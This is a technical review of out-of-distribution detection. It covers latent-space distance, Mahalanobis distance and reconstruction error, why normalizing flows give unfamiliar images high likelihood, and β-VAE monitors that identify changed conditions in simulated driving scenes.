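| C | Simulated, no noise | 48.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| C | Measured | 15.8% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| D | Simulated, no noise | 90.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
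| D | Measured | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |

Model D can classify an input correctly even when it is far from the training data. More than 90 percent of the noise-free simulated images are outliers, even though the set includes the 806 training images as they were before noise was added, and the model classifies 93.2 percent of those outliers correctly. A likely reason is that removing the noise mostly changes latents with similar weights for every class, although Rainey and colleagues did not test this.

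Some measured images are close to the training data but still get the wrong label, and this is clearest in model A. It mislabels 23.7 percent of the measured images that count as close. These 223 images make up more than half of its 417 errors on measured images, so discarding every outlier would still leave most of the errors. A small change is enough to cause an error if it affects the latents that separate two similar classes.

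Distance predicts error to some extent among measured images, where all four models are 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on outliers than on the rest. But this pattern disappears when the measured images are pooled with noise-free simulated ones. Model A is then about 84 percent accurate on both outliers and the rest, and models B and C are slightly more accurate on the outliers. Someone who received a mixture of the two kinds of image would therefore learn very little about likely errors from distance alone.

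A set of 114 measured images taken from a much steeper angle gave a similar result. Model D had both the largest share of outliers (95.6 percent) and the highest accuracy (80.7 percent). Photographs of small objects and images of pure noise were all outliers in every model, so the method does detect very unusual inputs. Across all 50 classifiers, the share of images within the threshold correlated with accuracy only on the main measured set, and only weakly (r = 0.36).

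Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not a good proxy for accuracy. Their published results cover only one type of distance and one threshold, so a different measure might predict accuracy better.

### Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error

Ordinary distance treats a change of 2 in one latent the same as a change of 2 in any other, even if the first hardly varies in training and the second varies a lot. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

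D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

z is the encoding of the input, μ is the average encoding of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each latent varies and which latents vary together. With a single latent, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between z and μ. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the usual version for classifiers, which takes the distance to the nearest class average and uses one Σ for all classes. This detector did little better than guessing on dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

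Reconstruction error is a different way to judge whether an input is unusual. An autoencoder compresses the input with an encoder and tries to rebuild it with a decoder. Since it only learns to rebuild its training data, a large error suggests an unfamiliar input. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, pointed out that autoencoders rebuild some unfamiliar inputs very well, and that the encodings of these inputs may lie far from those of the training data.

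A two-dimensional example based on one in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows how this happens. Suppose the two coordinates of every training point are equal, and their value has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the training set. An autoencoder with one latent can rebuild all these points perfectly by storing the average of the two coordinates and outputting it twice.

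| Input | Latent | Output | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 | 16 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0 |

The point (10, 10) is far from the training data, but its coordinates are equal, so the model reconstructs it perfectly and only its distance in latent space shows that it is unusual. The point (4, 0) breaks the pattern of the training data but has an exactly average latent, so it can be detected only by its reconstruction error.

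Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from the training data. They also found similar failures in a nonlinear autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. One artificial image resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. This did not happen in every training run, so the problem is easy to miss.

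Denouden and colleagues added the two measures. They trained autoencoders on one digit at a time, set the threshold to accept 95 percent of that digit, and measured the share of other digits that were also accepted. For autoencoders trained on 8, adding the measures lowered that share from 99.8 to 62.5 percent. The combination helped for eight of the ten digits, but for 5 it raised the share from 27.2 to 65.6 percent.

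The better measure therefore depends on the data. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a study of inspection robots, Mahalanobis distance detected every OOD case, although it tended to overfit the data used to set its threshold. Reconstruction error was among the worst measures. All these results concern detection, and the radar experiment shows that even a good detector may predict errors poorly.

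### Unlike inputs with the same encoding

In the two-dimensional example, (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same latent, and so do (0, 4) and (−6, 10). No measure of distance in latent space can separate the points in either pair, because the encoder has discarded the difference between them. Any encoder that compresses its input this much must lose some information.

In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) gave ten datasets of random pixels, some mostly dark and some mostly bright, to autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. The autoencoders had between 2 and 20 latents. The smallest ones turned the noise into various familiar digits. With about 12 or more latents, each autoencoder produced much the same shape for all ten datasets, which resembled a character but was not a real digit. The shape changed with the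 number of latents and with the random seed, which sets the starting weights, so it reflects the particular network more than the noise.

Agarwala and colleagues also measured how each autoencoder stretches or shrinks small changes around an encoding. Two encodings that are close together must give similar measurements, but those for noise and digits were often very different, even where the noise came out looking like a digit. The decoder can therefore turn distant encodings into similar pictures, so an output that looks like a digit is only weak evidence that the input was encoded like one.

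In *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, Glazunov and Zarras (2023) found that unfamiliar inputs often land where there are no training encodings. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a small cloud of possible points and learn to keep these clouds near the centre of the latent space. In one experiment, they trained a VAE with a spherical latent space on the digits 0 and 1. The two digits formed separate clusters, and most 9s landed in the gap between them. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) reports that images altered to fool a network also tend to land in such gaps.

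An input in a gap between clusters of training data can still look normal by Mahalanobis distance. If the data form two clusters, their overall average may lie in the empty space between them, and an input near that average has a distance close to zero. Distance to the nearest training example, or to the nearest class average, detects such inputs better.

The finding depends on a restriction Glazunov and Zarras placed on the encoder, which forced every input to land within a limited region. In ordinary VAEs, they found that some unfamiliar images landed far outside the training data, up to about seven standard deviations from the centre, while others landed near the centre. A VAE can also estimate how probable an input is, but this estimate has its own problems.

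Even when an encoding preserves what makes an input unusual, the distance may not reflect it. Li and colleagues calculated Mahalanobis distance in four ImageNet classifiers using only the directions most useful for recognizing a particular OOD dataset. This improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the OOD data to find those directions, and in one classifier the 32 best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. Measuring each latent's deviation separately, as researchers have done with driving scenes, at least shows which latents changed.

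### Predicting the accuracy of whole models

The evidence that latent space can predict failure is better for comparisons between models. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measures the shape of each class's encodings using only familiar images. Its two main measures are effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a class spreads out, and utility, which approaches zero as the encodings of a class shrink to a single point. Both give more weight to the encodings that matter most for separating the classes.

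Chou and colleagues trained many classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all reaching test accuracy between 88 and 95 percent. They then kept each encoder fixed, trained a new readout on images from other classes, and measured its accuracy. On the conference poster, they report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes, depending on the type of network. They interpret a low dimension as a sign that the encoder has specialized too much, keeping few features beyond those it needs for its training classes.

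They also tested the measures on published ImageNet classifiers that have an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but they performed better on new datasets only 37 percent of the time. The geometric measures picked the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Always choosing the older weights would have done almost as well, with 85 of the 126 right by the accuracies that Chou and colleagues list, and the measures ranked the older weights higher for all but one of the networks in those comparisons. For the three vision transformers, the measures were right in only 12 of 27. The CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence for the measures.

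Chou and colleagues also tested the original classifiers on corrupted versions of familiar images. Ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best on these images, and the geometric pattern did not carry over. Hazratian and Zia (2026), however, found geometric measures that predict accuracy on corrupted images in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. The two results are compatible because Hazratian and Zia used different measures, which describe how the encodings within a class connect to their nearest neighbours.

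This is consistent with the radar experiment. Suppose one model gets 80 percent of unusual images right and another gets 60 percent. A geometric measure may rank the two models correctly, but it gives each model only one value, so it can't identify the 20 percent of images that the better model gets wrong. Where the encoder places an image in latent space can determine the model's answer for that image. Over thousands of images, these effects largely cancel out, and average accuracy depends mainly on how much useful information the encoder keeps.

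Averaging is not enough. Rainey and colleagues also compared whole models, averaging each over 1,345 images, and found a correlation of 0.36. Their distance counted every direction in latent space, whether or not it helped to separate the classes. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, found a similar result when they compared datasets. Accuracy was not always low on datasets that differed greatly from the training data, and the separation between classes in latent space predicted accuracy better than that difference did.

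## Digits given to a model of clothing pictures

An encoder that compresses its input may discard what makes the input unusual. A normalizing flow is a generative model, meaning it can produce new data resembling its training data, and its encoder discards nothing. Each encoding has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and running the model backwards recovers the image. A flow also computes an exact likelihood for each image, which measures how probable the image is under the model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood often fails to identify unfamiliar inputs, even though it looks like a better test than distance in latent space. For example, a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

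In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the encodings of the digits, traced the failure to the layers that produce them, and changed those layers to test the explanation.

### How a flow computes a likelihood

Training pushes the encodings of the training images to look like random noise, in which every latent independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of this noise is highest at the all-zero vector and falls with distance from it. To turn the density of an encoding z into the density of the image x, the flow uses the change-of-variables formula:

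log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first term is the log density of the encoding under the noise distribution. In the second, ∂z/∂x is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each latent changes with each pixel. Its determinant is the factor by which the encoder enlarges a tiny region around the image. For example, if an image had only one pixel and the encoder doubled its value, inputs between 0 and 0.5 would map to encodings between 0 and 1. The same probability would be spread over half the range, so the density would be twice as high at the inputs as at their encodings. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when its encoding is close to zero and the encoder greatly stretches the space around the image.

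Kirichenko and colleagues studied two flows, RealNVP and Glow, built from affine coupling layers. Each layer keeps some pixels unchanged and uses them to alter the others:

y_keep = x_keep

y_change = (x_change + t(x_keep)) × exp(s(x_keep))

A small neural network inside the layer computes the shift t and the scale s from the kept pixels alone. The layer is easy to reverse because those pixels don't change, so t and s can be computed from them again. The log determinant is also easy to compute, since it is the sum of the s values. Later layers swap the roles of the two groups of pixels, so every pixel changes at some point.

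Training rewards large values of s, but a large s also magnifies the remainder of a hidden pixel after the shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden pixel is 0.80 and the network predicts 0.79, so t is −0.79. The remainder is 0.01, and the layer can multiply it by 50 and still get only 0.5. Multiplying by 50 adds log 50, about 3.9, to the log-likelihood. If the prediction were 0.30, the same factor would turn the remainder into 25, a value the noise almost never takes. A flow therefore gives high likelihood to images whose hidden pixels its layers predict well, regardless of what the images show.

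### Why the result was surprising

Kirichenko and colleagues trained both flows on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured how well likelihood separated clothing from the digits of MNIST. RealNVP scored 0.108 and Glow 0.133, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.108 means that a random picture of clothing has a higher likelihood than a random digit only about 11 percent of the time. Flows trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10 scored even lower, 0.060 and 0.055, against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. But flows trained on MNIST separated digits from clothing almost perfectly.

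The total probability that a flow assigns to all possible images is 1, so raising the likelihood of clothing has to lower the likelihood of some other images. These don't have to be digits, because most possible images are meaningless static and digits occupy a negligible part of the space. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, another one exists that has the same value on every training image and is as high as desired on any finite set of other images. Training likelihood alone therefore can't determine the likelihood of digits. That depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning which solutions the architecture and training procedure favour.

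They also ruled out the possibility that flows are unable to tell the datasets apart. When they trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated the two clearly. But this did not generalize. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### The digit in the encoding

When the clothing model encodes a digit, the result looks noisy, but the digit's edges are recognizable. Some of the noise comes from the random amount between 0 and 1 that the procedure adds to every input pixel, because pixel values are whole numbers and flows need continuous data. The same image therefore has a slightly different encoding each time. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged the encodings from 40 random draws, which cancelled much of the noise and left a clear outline of the digit.

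In a flow trained on faces, they also replaced the latents for a square in the middle of each image with random values and ran the flow backwards. The rest of the image barely changed, and a face appeared in the middle, even when the original was a photograph of a house number. The latents therefore correspond to positions in the image, much as pixels do.

These results show that the flow encodes how an image looks and not what it depicts, but they don't explain the high likelihood. If anything, a visible outline should mark the digit as unfamiliar, because the encoding of a familiar image is supposed to look like pure noise. The likelihood formula doesn't account for the outline because its log p_Z(z) term depends only on the distance of z from zero. Shuffling the latents would destroy the outline but leave this term unchanged.

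### Two ways to predict hidden pixels

To find out where the likelihood came from, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the predictions inside the coupling layers. These layers usually divide the pixels with a checkerboard mask, which hides every second pixel. Each hidden pixel then has visible neighbours on all sides, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. In a small RealNVP trained only on clothing, the networks in the coupling layers predicted the hidden pixels of digits as easily as those of clothing.

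This explains why digits get a high likelihood, and their simplicity explains why it is higher than clothing's. The values of s were especially large in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour, which make up most of a digit image. In such patches, a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black.

The second mechanism came to light when neighbours could no longer help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow of three coupling layers with a horizontal mask, which hides one half of the image at a time:

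1. The first layer had to predict the bottom half from the top. It did so poorly and hardly changed the image.
2. The second layer had to predict the top half from the bottom. Its prediction was nearly perfect, even for digits.
3. The third layer had to predict the bottom half from the top again, and this time it succeeded.

A network trained only on clothing pictures can't predict the top of a digit from the bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in small changes to the bottom half, and that the second layer decodes it. The third layer likewise uses information that the second has put into the top half. The researchers call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

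The argument by elimination is convincing because the second layer has no other source for the digit's top half. A more direct test would be to give the second layer the original bottom half, without the first layer's changes, and check that its prediction fails. Kirichenko and colleagues only hypothesize that co-adaptation also happens with the usual checkerboard mask.

### Changing the architecture to test the diagnosis

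If these two mechanisms cause the failure, obstructing them should lower the likelihood of digits relative to clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with three masks in flows of the same size. The third, the cycle mask, divides the image into quarters and predicts each from the previous one, so information about a quarter has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quarter.

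| Mask | Neighbours visible | Passing information | Trained on clothing, tested on digits | Trained on faces, tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Yes | Easy | Digits higher | House numbers higher |
| Horizontal | Mostly not | Easy | Digits higher, but by less | House numbers higher, but by less |
| Cycle | Mostly not | Harder | Clothing higher | House numbers slightly higher |

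Removing the neighbours helped, and making it harder to pass information helped further. On clothing, this was enough to reverse the average order.

They also narrowed the network inside each coupling layer by forcing its data through a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers, too few to copy an image in detail. As the bottleneck shrank, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. With only 10 numbers, the networks could no longer predict the hidden pixels of digits accurately, and in the middle layers their predictions for a digit looked like clothing. The bottleneck also helped a model trained on faces, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

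This is stronger evidence than a picture of latents, because the diagnosis led to predictions that could have failed. The outline of a digit in an encoding is compatible with many explanations and gives no specific reason to change the masks. Still, each modified flow is a different model from the one that failed. The bottleneck could also help for some other reason, since it restricts the network in general. The comparison of masks is cleaner because the size of the flow stays the same. Kirichenko and colleagues report both tests as histograms of likelihood without detection scores, so it is difficult to say how much of the failure the two mechanisms explain. The results on faces suggest that they don't explain all of it.

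In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) tried another architectural change. They added an attention mechanism to a flow and reported that it then detected outliers reliably.

### Likelihood of features instead of pixels

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on features instead of pixels. They encoded each image with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and gave RealNVP the resulting 1,792 numbers.

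| Trained on | Tested against | Score on pixels | Score on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| Faces (CelebA) | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.560 | 0.9999 |

The very large improvement fits the diagnosis, because a list of features has no neighbouring pixels to copy from. A smaller number of dimensions is unlikely to explain it, since the images have only 3,072 values. But EfficientNet had already learned from labelled photographs to separate many kinds of object, so the encoder may account for much of the improvement.

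Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, show how much the encoder matters. They estimated likelihood with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data step by step, and trained it on encodings of ImageNet photographs. Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, the score was 0.932 with the DINOv2 encoder and 0.638 with the MAE encoder. On photographs of plants and animals, the MAE version scored 0.414, worse than guessing. With DINOv2, a simple nearest-neighbour distance did about as well, averaging 0.931. Likelihood in a feature space can work well, but only if the encoder represents the relevant difference.

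### Newer generative models

The 2020 study mainly covers flows with coupling layers, on images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Newer image models mostly work differently, but their likelihoods often fail in the same way. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihood to house numbers. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) measured a score of 0.105 on the same pair of datasets with a continuous flow, which transforms an image gradually instead of in separate layers. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias toward simple images in a related type of model.

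Li and colleagues tested a larger diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss to approximate likelihood. It detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed on close-up textures. The model could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them, much as the clothing flow could fill in digits.

These models have no coupling layers, so the 2020 diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Lu, Hao and Chen (*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density in several kinds of model and found that simple images generally came first. For Glow, this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the Jacobian term and 0.588 with the density of the encoding. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues, because differences between images in Glow's Jacobian term come from the s values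 in its coupling layers.

Lu and colleagues then retrained the models on a single complex image. The new rankings still correlated strongly with the originals, at 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, which predicts images one piece at a time. Before any training, Glow's correlation was already 0.48, while iGPT's was 0.03. Glow's architecture therefore contributes to the bias, but iGPT acquires it in training, even when the training image is complex. PixelCNN++, which also predicts pixels in sequence, lost the ranking when trained on one image, with a correlation of only 0.13. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why the bias is so common. Predicting pixels from their surroundings is a plausible shared cause, since models like iGPT do this explicitly, whereas co-adaptation is specific to flows with alternating layers.

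Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the failure by entropy, which measures how varied a dataset is. They use this formula for the difference in average log-likelihood:

familiar − new = KL(new, model) − KL(familiar, model) + H(new) − H(familiar)

H is the entropy of a dataset, and KL measures how badly the model fits it. If the new images are much less varied than the familiar ones, the difference can be negative even when the model fits the familiar images perfectly. Kim and Yoon supported this by adding slight random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Glow's likelihood then separated the noisy images from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

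Noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so this experiment fits both explanations. The two are compatible, because low entropy reverses the order only if KL(new, model) is small enough, and it would be enormous if the flow gave digits almost no probability. The coupling layers explain why a model of clothing fits digits so well, which the formula does not.

TarFlow, the current leading design for flows, uses a transformer to predict each part of an image from earlier parts. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced it and reported likelihoods far better than the previous best. According to *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026), its layers still subtract a prediction and rescale the remainder, so training rewards accurate prediction just as in a coupling layer. TarFlow is therefore likely to fail in the same way, although the formula alone doesn't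 prove it. A better likelihood also doesn't guarantee better detection. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of various sizes on faces and found that, beyond a certain point, the models that fitted faces better were worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

Even a perfect likelihood can fail to show whether an input is familiar. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a cat, though both are familiar.

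The failure also occurs outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that artificially smoothed recordings of brain activity got higher likelihoods than normal ones, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in speech synthesis. But it did not occur in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), where likelihood fell as molecular structures became less familiar. Across eight datasets, the median likelihood also correlated strongly with a separate model's performance. Like the geometric measures for whole classifiers, that correlation concerns averages and not single inputs.

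Bomatter and colleagues tested whether the latents encoding an image look like independent draws from a bell curve, instead of computing a likelihood. This raised the score for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.105 to 0.946, so the encoding contained evidence that the likelihood did not use. The improvement against faces was smaller, from 0.496 to 0.671. The test also flagged some ordinary CIFAR-10 images, because large plain backgrounds leave visible patches in the encoding even when the image is familiar.

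## Driving scenes and finding which condition changed

When a self-driving car meets unfamiliar conditions, the right response depends on what has changed. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) gives the example of a controller trained only in dry cities. It might be safest to return control to the driver on a rural road, but in rain it might be safer to switch to a more cautious controller than to hand over to a driver who isn't paying attention.

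In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which condition had changed by finding a latent for each condition, such as rain or brightness. Their controller is a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images. It steered accurately in familiar weather, but the car hit a side wall in rain heavier than any in the training data. With a warning that rain was the problem, the car could have switched to a controller that uses radar.

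### How a β-VAE encourages separate latents

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as one bell curve per latent, with mean μ and variance σ², and tries to rebuild the image from a random value on each curve. Training minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + β × (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₙ)

KLⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of latent j, measures how much that latent's curve differs from the standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger β.

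A latent that stays at the standard normal for every image adds nothing to the loss but carries no information. For a latent to record rain, its mean has to move with the amount of rain, and its curve has to be narrow enough to distinguish light rain from heavy. Both raise its KL divergence. As β grows, that divergence adds more to the loss, so the latent has to improve the reconstruction more to offset it. Recording the same rain in two latents raises the total divergence further and improves the reconstruction little, which favours one latent per condition. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes raising β as narrowing the bottleneck that information about the image has to pass through.

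*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) tested the idea on simple images that varied in position, size and rotation. With β = 4, five of the ten latents represented these properties and the rest returned to the standard normal. With β = 0, the information was mixed across the latents.

However, the loss has no term for rain or brightness, so a larger β can't guarantee that latents match the conditions a person would name. Conditions that often occur together are especially hard to separate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that when two properties were correlated, two latents each encoded both of them.

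### A small KL calculation

For a bell curve, the KL divergence from the standard normal has a simple formula:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The values below are invented, for a latent that tracks rain:

| Scene | μ | σ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −1.0 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Light rain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| Heavy rain | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.83 |

Heavy rain gives ½ (6.25 + 0.1 + 2.30 − 1) = 3.83, well above the value for light rain, so a monitor calibrated on light rain would detect the change. It would not detect the rain stopping, because the formula squares μ and gives the same result for μ = −1 and μ = 1.

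### Linking latents to conditions

Ramakrishna and colleagues generated eight training scenes of 750 images each in CARLA, a driving simulator. They then took five steps:

1. **Partition the scenes.** Three scenes with different amounts of rain formed one group, and three with different brightness formed another.
2. **Choose β and the number of latents.** An automatic search tried networks with 30 to 200 latents and values of β from 1 to 5. It settled on 30 latents and β = 1.4.
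3. **Measure each latent's response.** For every pair of successive images in a scene, they computed how much each latent's KL divergence changed, and averaged the changes over the scene. A latent scores highly for a condition if this average varies a lot between the scenes in that condition's group.
4. **Select the latents that respond most.** This left five latents, which together detect whether an image is unusual.
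5. **Link a latent to each condition.** Latent 2 had the highest score for rain and latent 25 the highest for brightness.

The search in step 2 maximized the mutual information gap. For each condition, this is the mutual information between the condition and its most informative latent, minus the same quantity for the second most informative latent, divided by the condition's entropy. A gap of 1 would mean perfect separation. The best network had a gap of 0.0018, so by this measure its latents barely separated the conditions.

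The scores from step 3 also overlap a lot. Latent 2 scored 0.09 for rain and 0.07 for brightness, so calling it "rain" seems generous. Latent 25 scored 0.06 for rain and 0.16 for brightness.

While the car is driving, the monitor computes the average KL divergence of the five latents for each new image. It then calculates what share of 2,000 calibration images held back from the training scenes have a value at least as high. A low share means the image is unusual, and the monitor raises an alarm when low shares persist over a window of 20 images. It does the same for latents 2 and 25 separately to identify which condition changed.

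This test is one-sided. If a latent's KL divergence falls to zero, every calibration image has a value at least as high, so the test does not flag the new image. An attribution measured from zero likewise assigns that latent no contribution.

### Detection rates and running time

In the example runs that Ramakrishna and colleagues show, the monitor identified the right condition every time:

| Change in the scene | Detector | Rain latent | Brightness latent |
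|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – |
| Rain from 40 to 60 percent | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| Brightness from 25 to 60 percent | Alarm | – | Alarm |
| Both above the training range | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| New road | Alarm | – | – |

The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.98 percent. Its sensitivity was at least 96 percent for both rain and brightness. On the new road, the monitor ruled out rain and brightness with a precision of only 46 percent over 20 repeated runs. Ramakrishna and colleagues print the formulas for precision and recall the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the F1 score but makes the sensitivity and precision figures hard to interpret.

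Selecting a few latents worked clearly better than using all of them. For three other combinations of β and number of latents, the detector had a higher F1 score with five selected latents than with the full set, and better minimum sensitivity in two of the three.

It also cut the running time from about 400 milliseconds per image to 74, just under the 77 milliseconds between camera images. The alarm came about 12.6 images after the change, or roughly one second. The test car travelled only about half a metre in that time, but a car at motorway speed would have travelled about 30 metres.

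There is much less evidence from real roads. In nuImages, a collection of photographs taken from cars, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians and tested on one scene that lacked one or the other. The detector flagged 65 of the test scene's 70 images, and the pedestrian latent flagged all but the first nine. The traffic latent did not signal a change, but it's unclear whether that was correct, because they describe the traffic in one place as mostly within the training range and in another as mostly zero, which would have been unfamiliar.

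### The same method on different scenes

Rahiminasab and colleagues later repeated the procedure on other CARLA scenes. Two of them had helped develop the original method, so they had little reason to make it look bad. The team trained on low and moderate rain in two simulated cities, then tested on no rain, heavy rain and a third city.

The procedure chose latent 125 for both rain and city, so it could not distinguish the two. The latent scored 0.70 at detecting rain, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.25 at detecting the new city, because it usually gave the familiar cities higher unusualness scores than the new one.

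To fix this, they assigned latents to conditions before training, reserving latent 3 for rain and latent 6 for the city. They trained on groups of images that differed in only one of the two conditions. Extra loss terms rewarded the reserved latent for changing with its condition and penalized the other latents for doing so. The scores rose to 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for city.

They also fitted a mixture of bell curves to each reserved latent's values on familiar images, and used this mixture in place of the standard normal as the basis for comparison. They flagged values that were improbable under the mixture, whether too high or too low. This can detect a dry road after training on rain, which the one-sided test may miss.

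The improved version also runs on small computers. In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) trained an encoder with half as many neurons to imitate the original. On a Jetson Nano, a cheap computer for embedded devices, the smaller encoder took 54 milliseconds per image instead of 132. The scores fell substantially, to about 0.86 for rain and 0.80 for city.

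### A changed scene and a failed controller

Even a perfect rain latent would show only that the amount of rain had changed, not whether the change affected steering. The β-VAE is separate from the steering network, and its training doesn't depend on steering. It has to encode whatever helps rebuild the image, including a grey sky that the controller may ignore. A faint lane marking may hardly affect the reconstruction but matter a great deal for steering. As with the radar classifiers, an unusual encoding need not mean an error, even when it comes from the model under test.

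In the 2021 simulations, Ramakrishna and colleagues changed the rain and brightness settings and saw the steering go wrong. This is good evidence that both affected the steering, but it comes from the simulator, not the latents. On a real road, nobody can replay the same moment without the rain, so an alarm from the rain latent doesn't show whether rain caused a steering error.

A better approach is to measure in advance which changes harm the controller. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) does this for camera-based driving by varying a chosen number of factors at a time, such as weather, season or time of day, and recording how performance changes. With these measurements, an alarm from the rain latent would be much more useful, because it would show that conditions had changed in a way already known to cause errors.

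### Snow without a snow latent

A β-VAE trained without snow has no training signal for learning a snow latent, so it has to encode a snowy road using the latents it has. Snow brightens the ground and falling flakes may look like raindrops, so the brightness and rain latents could both change. The monitor would then flag rain and brightness, and the car might respond incorrectly. The encoder might instead discard the features that distinguish snow, and then the monitor would raise no alarm.

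In the example run on the new road, the detector raised an alarm and neither named latent did, which correctly indicates that something else had changed. This is the ideal result, but the 46 percent precision over repeated runs suggests that it can't be relied on, and the overlap between latents 2 and 25 makes confusion more likely.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of leakage is limited. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) found that when one property of an image was out of distribution, models still read most of the other properties correctly. The 2020 study of correlated properties found that new combinations of familiar properties were encoded in sensible places in latent space. But these results concern new values or combinations of properties that varied in training, so they are much more reassuring about unusually heavy rain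 than about snow. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found that well-separated latents support robust predictions as long as the encoder stays in distribution, and snow would violate that condition.

### Reading a robot policy's own activations

Recent work on robot arms often inspects the policy, the network that turns observations into actions, instead of using a separate encoder. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction.

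In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of one such policy, OpenVLA, to recognize the moments just before a failure. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. In the failed attempts, the probe scored 0.972 at separating the last moments before failure from earlier ones. That score is probably too high, because the training and test attempts had the same tasks and starting positions. The score fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of covered, and the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt even with a normal image.

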